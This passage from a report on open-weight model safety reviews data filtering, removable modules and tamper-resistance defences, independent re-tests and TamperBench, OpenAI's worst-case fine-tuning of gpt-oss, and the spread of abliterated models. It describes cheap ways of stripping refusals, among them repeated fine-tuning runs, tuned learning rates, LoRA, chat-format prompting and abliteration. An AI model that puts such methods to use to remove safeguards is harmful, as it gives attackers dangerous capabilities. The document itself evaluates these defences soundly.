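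The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table shows how much computation this took for models trained with the widest filter, in exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), and the approximate cost of renting the chips.

| Model size | Predicting viral sequences | Predicting mutation effects |
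|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 ($1) | under 0.15 (under $1) |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 ($14–15) | 0.6–1.2 ($2–4) |
| 3 billion | 14–24 ($47–79) | 4.8–7.1 ($16–23) |

The sequence figures for the two smaller models are for proteins from viruses that infect bacteria or are unclassified. Restoring capability on dangerous viruses was cheaper. In the 650-million-parameter model, restoring it for proteins from pathogens on official control lists took only 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or about $4 to $6.

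Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective, but that someone with modest computing power and the right data can undo it. The computing power needed rises with model size, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

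The trend may also be different for language models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Larger language models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to recover the lost medical knowledge, whereas larger protein models needed more.

### The cost to specialists and their neighbours

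A vaccine laboratory can undo the protein filter for the same $80 as an attacker. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest models on laboratory measurements, as such a laboratory might. A filtered model that had first relearned the viral sequences came within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins, while one that skipped this step ended 0.063 lower. The filter therefore does little harm to vaccine researchers who know about it and can retrain the model, but they would lose more if it were harder to undo. A filter can deter attackers without burdening these researchers only if they have better access to the data than attackers do.

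Training on permitted data can also bring back part of what a filter removed. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model as it was before any fine-tuning. The WikiText result therefore doesn't apply to all harmless fine-tuning, since WikiText was much further from the missing subject than these protein measurements were.

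A low WMDP score counts as success for a filtered language model, but it also means the model is less useful to researchers who develop vaccines based on viral vectors. One category of WMDP questions covers these vectors, for example which ones carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, and the researchers need to know this too. They can put the relevant papers in the prompt, since filtered models use such information well, but they have to know which papers to look for.

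Filtering can also harm neighbouring fields. Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of the training data, and their largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Scores fell slightly in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and didn't fall noticeably in other subjects.

By removing individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, the researchers preserved more of the models' ability in biology for the same loss of medical ability, probably because a useful biology article may contain only a few medical sentences. Refusal training on medical questions also worked about twice as well for models filtered this way as for an unfiltered model, without notably increasing refusals of ordinary requests. When whole documents had been removed, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

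In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured a larger loss in biology. They also removed medical text, and compared filtering alone with filtering plus suppression, which adds one training step that makes medical text less probable after every 50 ordinary steps. The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much the loss on correct exam answers rose compared with an unfiltered model, so higher numbers mean less knowledge. The last column shows how much medical text the model had to be trained on before it predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model.

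| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine | Text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removing individual tokens | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, then RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Removing documents, with suppression | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Removing documents reduced performance in biology about a third as much as in medicine, and barely affected other subjects. With suppression, medicine took 20 times as long to relearn as with filtering alone, and there was a modest further loss in biology. In the smallest models, suppression doubled the loss in biology and made medicine take only three times as long to relearn.

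Even so, 2.09 million tokens is very little text, about as much as 20 novels, and the protection from simple filtering lasted for only about one novel's worth. O'Brien and colleagues needed far more text partly because they tested answers to questions. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical papers, which fine-tuning on medical papers improves directly, perhaps before the model has learned many facts. At the end of their attack, models with suppression were still worse at medical questions than filtered ones.

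For a general-purpose model, a narrow filter seems reasonable. Most users lose almost nothing, and the specialists who lose something can retrain the model or supply the missing papers. The case for filtering is much weaker for a protein model, because virologists are among its main users and attackers can find the missing sequences as easily as virologists can. A wider filter that removes 8% of all documents to catch a much smaller amount of hazardous text will also remove material useful to many biologists who don't work on dangerous viruses.

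### Removable parameters

Instead of leaving dangerous material out, a developer can train on all the data but confine the dangerous knowledge to a few parameters and delete them before release. Shilov and colleagues tried this with biology as the forbidden subject, on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology. If θ_bio stands for these parameters and θ_rest for all the others, training follows three rules:

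- On an article labelled as biology, set the gradient for θ_rest to zero, so that only θ_bio learns from it.
- On some of the other articles, set θ_bio to zero, so that the model learns to work without it.
- On all remaining articles, train every parameter as usual.

After training, the developer sets θ_bio to zero permanently.

The method is meant to handle biology text that the labels miss. Once θ_bio has begun to specialise, unlabelled biology text also changes mainly θ_bio. In a separate test with Spanish as the forbidden subject, a model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on about one million. An ordinary filter would have left all 144 million in the training data, and the model would have learned from them as usual.

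On Wikipedia, the method removed more knowledge of biology than either of two filters. The weaker filter left out only biology articles, while the stricter one also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The model's performance in those neighbouring subjects was between that of the two filtered models. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens after either the method or the stricter filter, 85 million after the weaker filter and 13 million after RMU. The method reduced training efficiency on general knowledge by about 5%.

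*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a separate module to the model for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can switch any combination of modules on or off. In models with 800 million parameters, GRAM came close to the results of five separately filtered models, both in the subjects it kept and in those it removed, using a fifth of the training compute.

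They express performance as the fraction of ordinary training that would give the same result. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM reduced this fraction to 0.60 in the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Much of the remaining 0.60 reflects a general command of language rather than knowledge of virology or nuclear physics.

GRAM's resistance to attack is less certain. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on only about half a million tokens per removed subject, compared with the 305 million used against the Deep Ignorance models. They expect a larger attack to restore some of the missing ability, as it would in a filtered model. They also haven't tested how later instruction or safety training affects the separation between modules.

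A removable virology module can still help vaccine researchers because the developer keeps it. A company that hosts the model could switch the module on for a laboratory it has vetted and leave it off for everyone else. This works less well with open weights. The publisher can delete the module before release, but if it gives laboratories the complete model to run themselves, a single leaked copy would make the module available to anyone.

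## What happens when defences face stronger tests

The researchers who invent a defence usually run the first attacks on it, and they choose the data, settings and number of runs. Outside testers have mostly found much less resistance. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but independent testers have found that the best defences withstand only several hundred.

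### RepNoise and TAR re-examined

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the claims for two defences, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise's inventors had reported that a defended Llama 2 model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's inventors had reported that dangerous biology knowledge stayed suppressed for up to 5,000 steps in tests with 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues attacked the inventors' released models using only fine-tuning, which both defences were meant to withstand.

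Repeating the attacks was enough to overturn both claims. The original RepNoise code always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of these runs, but at two of the three learning rates the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

They repeated three attacks on TAR, five times each. According to the original paper, two of these attacks had left accuracy on the biology part of WMDP near chance, and the third had raised it to about 45%. When repeated, the most successful run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, not far below the undefended model's 71%. Each run took roughly 0.4 to 0.9 exaFLOPs of computing, which would cost a few dollars at the chip prices that Maiwald and colleagues used.

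When fine-tuning runs are cheap, a defence that usually works gives little protection. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, an attacker who runs it ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

When Qi and colleagues replaced the inventors' own training code with a widely used standard library, the attacks succeeded more consistently, and RepNoise gave no more protection than ordinary Llama 2 safety training. They also found errors in the original RepNoise evaluation. For example, 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used to build and attack the defence.

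TAR seems to depend partly on making training unstable. In the first few steps of some attacks, the gradients were so large that the updates probably damaged the model. When Qi and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule, training stayed stable and consistently recovered most of the missing knowledge.

TAR's inventors had reported that LoRA largely defeated their defence. But only two of their 28 attacks used LoRA, and their main result was an average over all 28. If two attacks raised accuracy to 70% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the average would be 28%, which looks like a success even though an attacker would just use LoRA.

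### Knowledge that was still there

The first version of the TAR model still showed some of its suppressed knowledge without further training. It scored near chance on WMDP when the researchers used the test's plain question format. When they put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the whole reply, it scored above 45%.

Harmless fine-tuning also restored much of the suppressed knowledge in the later version of TAR. Qi and colleagues trained that version on the permitted part of a biology dataset, which contained none of the material TAR was meant to suppress, and WMDP accuracy largely recovered. TAR's own economics test had not shown this recovery, but it used gentler training and a subject further from biology. A biologist with legitimate data could therefore undo the safeguard by accident.

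RepNoise had a similar weakness. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. However, both sets of examples were unusual. One taught the model to adopt an obedient persona, and the other consisted of the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected for their resemblance to harmful data.

Both results suggest that the defences mostly hid information rather than removing it, as circuit breakers do.

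### How the inventors responded

TAR's inventors traced the chat-format problem to the training data meant to preserve general ability, which contained a significant amount of the forbidden material. They removed that material and trained a new model, and Qi and colleagues confirmed that changing the format no longer revealed the knowledge.

They also found that a standard software library had been overriding their random seeds, so their test attacks used only example orders already used to train the defence. After correcting this, they saw the same variation at 1,000 steps as Qi and colleagues had. The revised *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims resistance to hundreds of steps and reports that nearly all attacks still failed consistently at 500. Even this narrower claim depends on the attacker's settings, since Rosati and colleagues later recovered the knowledge much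 sooner at higher learning rates.

*Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, acknowledges the problem with seeds in an appendix. The defence withstood three passes through the harmful data with one seed but failed after a single pass with another, at the same learning rate. The paper leaves averages over seeds out of its main results because of this sensitivity, which it calls a limitation. The repeated attacks in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* showed the same instability.

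Qi and colleagues suggest that the inventors of such defences limit their claims, as manufacturers of safes do. They don't conclude that the defences are worthless. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't mean that the safe can't be opened. A comparable claim for TAR would specify 500 steps, the types of fine-tuning and the range of learning rates.

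### What TAR cost ordinary users

The original tests also understated how much TAR reduced the model's usefulness. TAR's inventors measured general ability mainly with MMLU. In the new tests, the biology version lost about 11 points on that benchmark. Qi and colleagues also tested a wider range of tasks. The table compares ordinary Llama 3 8B with the corrected TAR model, using the more favourable of two prompt formats for each test.

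| Test | Llama 3 8B | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School maths | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Harmful requests answered, from the 2023 set of 330 | 4.3% | 18.8% |

On MMLU the model only has to give the right letter a higher probability than the other three. The other tasks require it to write an answer, and the TAR model often wrote nonsense. It also answered harmful requests on subjects other than biology more often, probably because the new training had weakened its original refusals.

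Correcting the training data made the model less useful to biologists. Qi and colleagues asked 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the fluency of the answers by their perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model (lower is better). The perplexity was 3.8 for ordinary Llama 3, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the corrected one. The first TAR model could discuss ordinary biology but still revealed dangerous knowledge in the chat format. The correction stopped this, but the model then often answered harmless questions with gibberish.

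### Longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues tested defences by letting the attack run for longer, which doesn't require even the little skill or patience needed to try different seeds and schedules. They applied six defences, including Booster, SDD and CTRAP, to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes.

Harm rose by an average of 0.37 across the 72 runs, on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. The defences made practically no difference at the highest learning rate, where the six defended Llama 3.1 models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

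The attacker didn't always have to sacrifice the model's general ability either. Vaccine is a defence that trains refusals while disturbing the model's activations. An attack on a Llama 2 model defended this way raised its harm score from 0.01 to 0.39 and its general ability from 45% to 54%.

One defence, VAA, kept harm below 0.07 throughout every attack on the model Zephyr. VAA trains a model to keep its safe answers when its weights change slightly. But it reduced Zephyr's general ability from 66% to 43% before any attack. The researchers used one seed per run and stopped after three passes, so other seeds or more training might still defeat it. On Llama 3.1, VAA did no better than the other defences.

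Zloczower and colleagues reviewed 15 defences and attribute the failures to their design. Each defence protects the model against a limited version of an attack, such as a few simulated steps or small changes to the weights. An attacker who keeps training eventually exceeds those limits.

### TamperBench

Defences are hard to compare across papers because each team picks its own attacks and measures. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test defences in the same way. They tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five published versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences.

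The benchmark has nine types of tampering:

- harmless full fine-tuning and harmless LoRA, which represent accidents
- harmful full fine-tuning, harmful LoRA and harmful fine-tuning in several languages
- three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with tricks from jailbreak prompts
- an attack that alters the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing its weights

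For each model and type of tampering, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings, for a total of 7,560 trials. The researchers reported the most harmful result among the trials that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its original value.

All 21 models failed, each with a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90 for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defence. The next table gives the average score across all 21 models for each type of harmful fine-tuning.

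| Type of attack | Average harm |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a backdoor | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning in several languages | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a change of style | 0.76 |

The first type of attack did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models, but ordinary fine-tuning did nearly as much. A developer therefore can't protect a model by blocking only the first type.

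Ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, had no consistent effect on resistance. Average harm after malicious attacks was 0.76 for the post-trained Qwen3 4B and 0.84 for its base version. In the Llama family, the post-trained models were usually more harmful after attack than their base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers rather than because they refused less often.

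Larger models were no safer in a smaller set of trials with harmful LoRA. Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for Llama 3 8B, and Qwen3 32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3 8B.

### The defended models

Two of the five published defences showed some benefit. TAR lowered worst-case harm from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model, so some of the reduction in harm may be because the model was less capable.

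This result contradicts the claims of TAR's inventors less sharply than the biology tests did, because TamperBench measures refusals and the inventors had reported only a modest benefit on refusals.

Contrastive representation learning (CRL) builds on circuit breakers and trains the model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless content apart. CRL barely reduced harm after malicious fine-tuning. Average harm was 0.85 with and without it, and the worst case fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. After harmless fine-tuning, average harm was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it, and CRL left the MMLU-Pro score at about 0.45.

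CRL therefore offers some protection against accidents with little loss of general ability. The figures probably overstate how much damage a typical honest user would do, because the search chose the most harmful of 40 settings even when the training data were harmless. A company that fine-tunes a few times with ordinary settings is unlikely to choose the most harmful one.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, using the settings from the original papers. On Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune left average harm after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. T-Vaccine and CTRL ruined the Llama models' general ability, and harm still averaged at least 0.70.

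### Weaker attacks

Several of these defences were designed for weaker attacks than TamperBench's, so Hossain and colleagues added a LoRA attack limited to 64 steps, with at most 2% harmful data. They searched for the best settings for Booster and a version of TAR against this attack, then searched again for the attack settings that did the most damage to the newly defended models.

Tuning the defences lowered the harm score after the weak attack. The largest drop was with Booster on Qwen3 8B, from 0.56 to 0.07. Harm fell from 0.56 to 0.41 with Booster on the Llama 3 8B base model, and from 0.39 to 0.22 with TAR on Llama 3 8B Instruct. In five of six cases, tuning also reduced the loss of general ability caused by the defence. For example, Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Llama 3 8B Instruct by 0.14 with the original settings and by 0.08 after tuning.

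Tuning made almost no difference against the full-strength LoRA attack. Harm reached at least 0.82 for every combination of model and defence, with or without tuning.

A publisher might still want a defence like the tuned Booster. The weak attack resembles the retailer's situation, with a few abusive messages among thousands of ordinary ones, and on Qwen3 8B the defence prevented nearly all the harm. But that test ran for only 64 steps, and the retailer would need 313 for a single pass through 5,000 chat logs in batches of 16. Tests of that length would show whether the protection lasts for ordinary jobs.

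The same defence may also discourage somewho tries one simple recipe and gives up. That benefit is less secure with open weights, because a determined attacker can publish the altered model for everyone else to download. This does not weaken the protection against accidents, since the retailer does not want to use someone else's altered version.

### Gaps in the benchmark

TamperBench measures usefulness mainly by general ability, not by accuracy on a newly learned harmless task. Its harmless fine-tuning runs test whether a model became more harmful, but not whether it learned what the user wanted to teach it. A defence like SpecDef, which blocks nearly all training, could therefore score very well even though nobody could adapt the model. CRL's good result after harmless fine-tuning has the same limitation, because a model that learns less may also keep more of its refusals.

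The results also depend on how harm is measured. After tampering, increases in the StrongREJECT score correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other harm tests. The settings that look worst by one measure may therefore not be the worst by another, and the reported worst case could be too low.

Resistance to fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee resistance to changes that need no training, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out.

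Hossain and colleagues exclude defences that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, though their software could test them. Their finding that current defences fail therefore applies to trained refusals, not to filtered pretraining data. After an attack, a filtered model might well comply with every harmful request and score badly on StrongREJECT, but still lack the knowledge to give useful help with a biological weapon.

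## Weighing benefit against harm when releasing a model

Independent tests keep showing that attackers can undo a model's refusals, so a developer who publishes weights should assume that someone will. The decision then depends on what honest users gain and on what attackers could do that they can't do already. Let B be the benefit to honest users, H the harm attackers could do once they have the model, and H₀ the harm they could do with what already exists. Publishing is worthwhile if

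B > H − H₀.

Nobody can measure these quantities in a common unit, but invented numbers help show how they interact. If B is 10, H is 53 and H₀ is 50, the added harm is only 3, so the developer should publish. If existing models were weaker and H₀ were 20, the same model would add 33 units of harm.

A defence against fine-tuning can reduce both the benefit and the harm of releasing a model. Suppose that a release brings 10 units of benefit, 6 of them from fine-tuning, and adds 3 units of harm. If the defence preserves 70% of the benefit from fine-tuning, honest users lose 1.8 units, so it has to prevent more than 60% of the added harm to be worth applying.

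A developer can publish a withheld model later but can't recall copies of a published one, so waiting is valuable when the harm is uncertain. Suppose publishing a model has a benefit of 10 units, with a 90% chance that the added harm is 3 and a 10% chance that it is 100. The expected harm is 12.7, so publishing at once loses 2.7 units on average. If a test could show which level of harm is correct, and the money and delay it required amounted to 1 unit, the developer would publish only in the milder case and gain 0.9 × 7 − 1 = 5.3 units on average.

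### What extra training steps are worth

A defence that makes attackers train for longer helps only if the cost exceeds what they can or will pay. That cost is roughly

trial runs × steps per run × cost per step.

Forty fine-tuning runs of 100 steps each cost $40 at one cent a step. A defence that makes each run ten times as long raises the cost to $400, which may put off a hobbyist but not a criminal group with $10,000. Casper said in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that current defences fail after just dozens of steps of malicious fine-tuning. At that price, such a run costs less than a dollar.

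An attacker can also switch to another model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks. Protecting the refusals of an equally capable model would therefore hardly hinder attackers in those fields, though it could still prevent accidents like the retailer's. Tamper resistance can prevent the most harm in a model clearly more capable than every open alternative, but attackers would also spend the most to break that model.

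### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Developers of open models had usually measured how often the released version refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* criticises this practice because attackers can change the released version.

The researchers worked with a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

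Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests reduced its refusals to nearly zero, with little effect on its general abilities. The researchers then trained one version on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 capture-the-flag computer security challenges. They never released either version.

OpenAI's internal safety rules rate a model's capability in biology as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared the biology version of gpt-oss mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below that level. They also tested three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table shows the results.

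| Biology test | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Clearly better |

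On the long-answer test, the released model scored zero because it always refused. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at debugging protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that task. In separate tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

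Training in computer security achieved much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model must chain several steps, every model scored 0% without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these security tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and trouble using tools. The researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each, which is feasible on an attacker's own machines but risky on a live system, where someone might notice the attempts.

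The study also found no clear benefit from OpenAI's data filtering, which had roughly halved several biology datasets used in pretraining. After similar training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had not had this reduction. But halving the data is much weaker than the filtering in Deep Ignorance, which removed nearly all of it.

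According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI released the model, and its researchers write that their results contributed to the decision.

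OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals and judged that the model would still not be capable enough to add much harm, so the release decision did not depend on tamper resistance. That reasoning fails once models become more capable. The researchers expected that even small open models might reach High capability, and that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to prevent fine-tuning for certain tasks.

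They also acknowledged that a real attacker might do better. Their datasets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and the security challenges included no previously unknown flaws in real software. GLM-5.3 is a further reason for caution about the security result. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the model's developer, Zhipu (Z.ai), as saying that it has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this training included practice at finding vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai has far more expertise than most attackers, but its result suggests that OpenAI's small gain in 2025 does not show how much further training can improve newer models.

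### Existing models as a baseline

OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools, so it underestimated what attackers could already do with them. It therefore set H₀ too low and overstated the harm that gpt-oss would add. This favours the decision to publish, but existing models may also have been more dangerous than the test showed.

The closed model o3 is a less convincing baseline for added harm. In biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the public version. But the provider of a hosted model can watch for misuse and close the attacker's account, whereas anyone can run gpt-oss privately. An open model with the same test scores as o3 could therefore be more useful to an attacker.

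Comparing new models with existing ones can also lead developers to approve a series of releases that together become dangerous. Suppose each new model adds 2 points on a scale of dangerous capability, and developers accept any release that adds less than 3. If the best open model starts at 40, ten acceptable releases will bring it to 60. OpenAI's researchers warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

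The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says that the baseline keeps changing and objects that developers apply it internally, without outside oversight. The baseline has changed quickly in computer security. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

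Comparing a model with those already released is still the right way to judge what one more release would change, because nobody can recall the earlier models. This comparison can't show whether the total danger has become too great, so a developer also needs a fixed limit. OpenAI's High threshold was such a limit, although OpenAI set it and judged its own model against it.

### Tests before releases in 2026

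OpenAI's example doesn't seem to have become standard practice. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. According to *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be open, found strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured, and concluded that the model met its thresholds for release. The announcement promised a full evaluation report but didn't mention malicious fine-tuning. Even if the released version refuses harmful requests well, that is weak evidence about what the model could do after an attacker fine-tunes it.

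Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks so that selected security partners could evaluate the model (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), and then published them under a permissive licence. Anthropic tested the model in September, too late for the results to affect the release. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, Anthropic removed the model's safeguards, and it then complied with every harmful request.

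AISI recommends that evaluators estimate an open model's worst-case capability under adversarial fine-tuning, and that auditors get the full model access needed to do this. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, recommends testing before an open release how well a model's refusals survive attempts to remove them. It also recommends extending legal obligations to companies that run such models for others. It notes that developers currently measure safety mostly in private, against their own standards, and don't have to publish the results.

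Few legal requirements apply specifically to modified open models. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that frontier models don't qualify, so their developers can't avoid these duties by publishing the weights. Meta has declined to sign the code of practice that sets out how to meet the duties. In the United States, an executive order of June 2, 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for AI developers.

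### Options between closed and open

A developer can also offer a model in ways that preserve some of the benefit of open weights.

| Option | What honest users can do | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | Adapt the model without owning any chips | Keeping their data in-house, studying the weights, and access if the service ends |
| Vetted access | Use a highly capable model once approved | Access for anyone without approval |
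| Delayed release | Everything, after a wait | Early access |
| Partly protected weights | Fine-tune most parameters on their own machines | Changing the protected part, and training on data that resembles harmful data |

Hosted fine-tuning works for the retailer, but not for a hospital that must keep patient records on its own computers or for a researcher who needs to examine the model's internals.

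OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for finding exploits. The bank's security team could probably get approval, while a student or an independent researcher might find it harder. If approved users received the weights, a single leak would undo the protection, as with removable modules.

Delaying a model's release burdens honest users less than other precautions do. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before making the weights public. The value of a delay depends on what the developer does in the meantime. Two weeks may be enough to warn software companies about newly found flaws, but not for most organisations to install the fixes.

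### Partly protected weights

*Gradient Immunity* proposes leaving most of a model's weights trainable while protecting a small component that blocks harmful training. The component contains a layer with a fixed matrix W, placed after the model's last transformer layer. If h is the model's internal state for a piece of text, written as a row of numbers, the layer's output is

O(h) = ((hW)hᵀ)h.

During training, the gradient passes back through this layer to reach the earlier ones. The gradient has three terms, each containing hW or hWᵀ. The developer collects harmful examples and chooses W so that both products are close to zero for those examples. The harmful examples then have almost no effect on the earlier layers, while other examples can train those layers normally.

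Suppose the internal state has only two numbers and W is diag(0, 1), which keeps the second number and discards the first. A harmful example at (1, 0) gives hW = (0, 0), so no gradient gets through. An ordinary example at (0.6, 0.8) gives (0, 0.8) and can train the model. A toxicologist's example at (1, 0.1) gives (0, 0.1). In practice, the method blocks every example whose hW is smaller than a threshold, to also stop harmful examples the developer didn't collect. With a threshold of 0.2, the toxicologist's example would have no effect on those layers either.

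The layer also distorts the model's internal state, so a second part, the inverse adapter, restores it. If the adapter were exact and gradients passed through both parts as usual, their effects would cancel and harmful training would work as before. The protection therefore depends on a gate that stops the gradient when hW is too small.

In six combinations of model and dataset, harmful requests succeeded about as often after the attack as before release. Most safe examples still passed the gate in the easier tests, but the trade-off between safety and usefulness was clearer on the BeaverTails dataset.

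The threat model in *Gradient Immunity* excludes the attacks that matter most for fully open weights. The attacker may choose the data and training software, but may not delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected component. The experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning with limited resources, such as one 80 GB GPU and about 100 harmful examples. The paper suggests that the provider could protect the component by encrypting it or integrating it closely with the rest of the model, but offers no finished method for doing so.

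The results are therefore relevant to a product whose provider can enforce those limits, but they provide little evidence about a model that users can download in full and change freely. Strong enforcement would also have drawbacks for honest users, because an encrypted component is harder to study and may restrict where the model can run.

### What happens after release

Modified versions of open models spread widely. In November, Stokel-Walker reported in the magazine *Transformer* that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives a similar figure of over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Abliteration edits the part of a model that controls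 refusal, so many of these models may never have gone through malicious fine-tuning. A defence that only resists fine-tuning might not have prevented them.

The tags don't show that anyone has used a model to cause harm. A security company may want a model that will write attack code for testing its own systems, and other users may simply dislike refusals. Tags can also miss uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, infers from their training data that some models are uncensored, including a version of Mistral 7B whose makers had deliberately removed safety-related content from that data.

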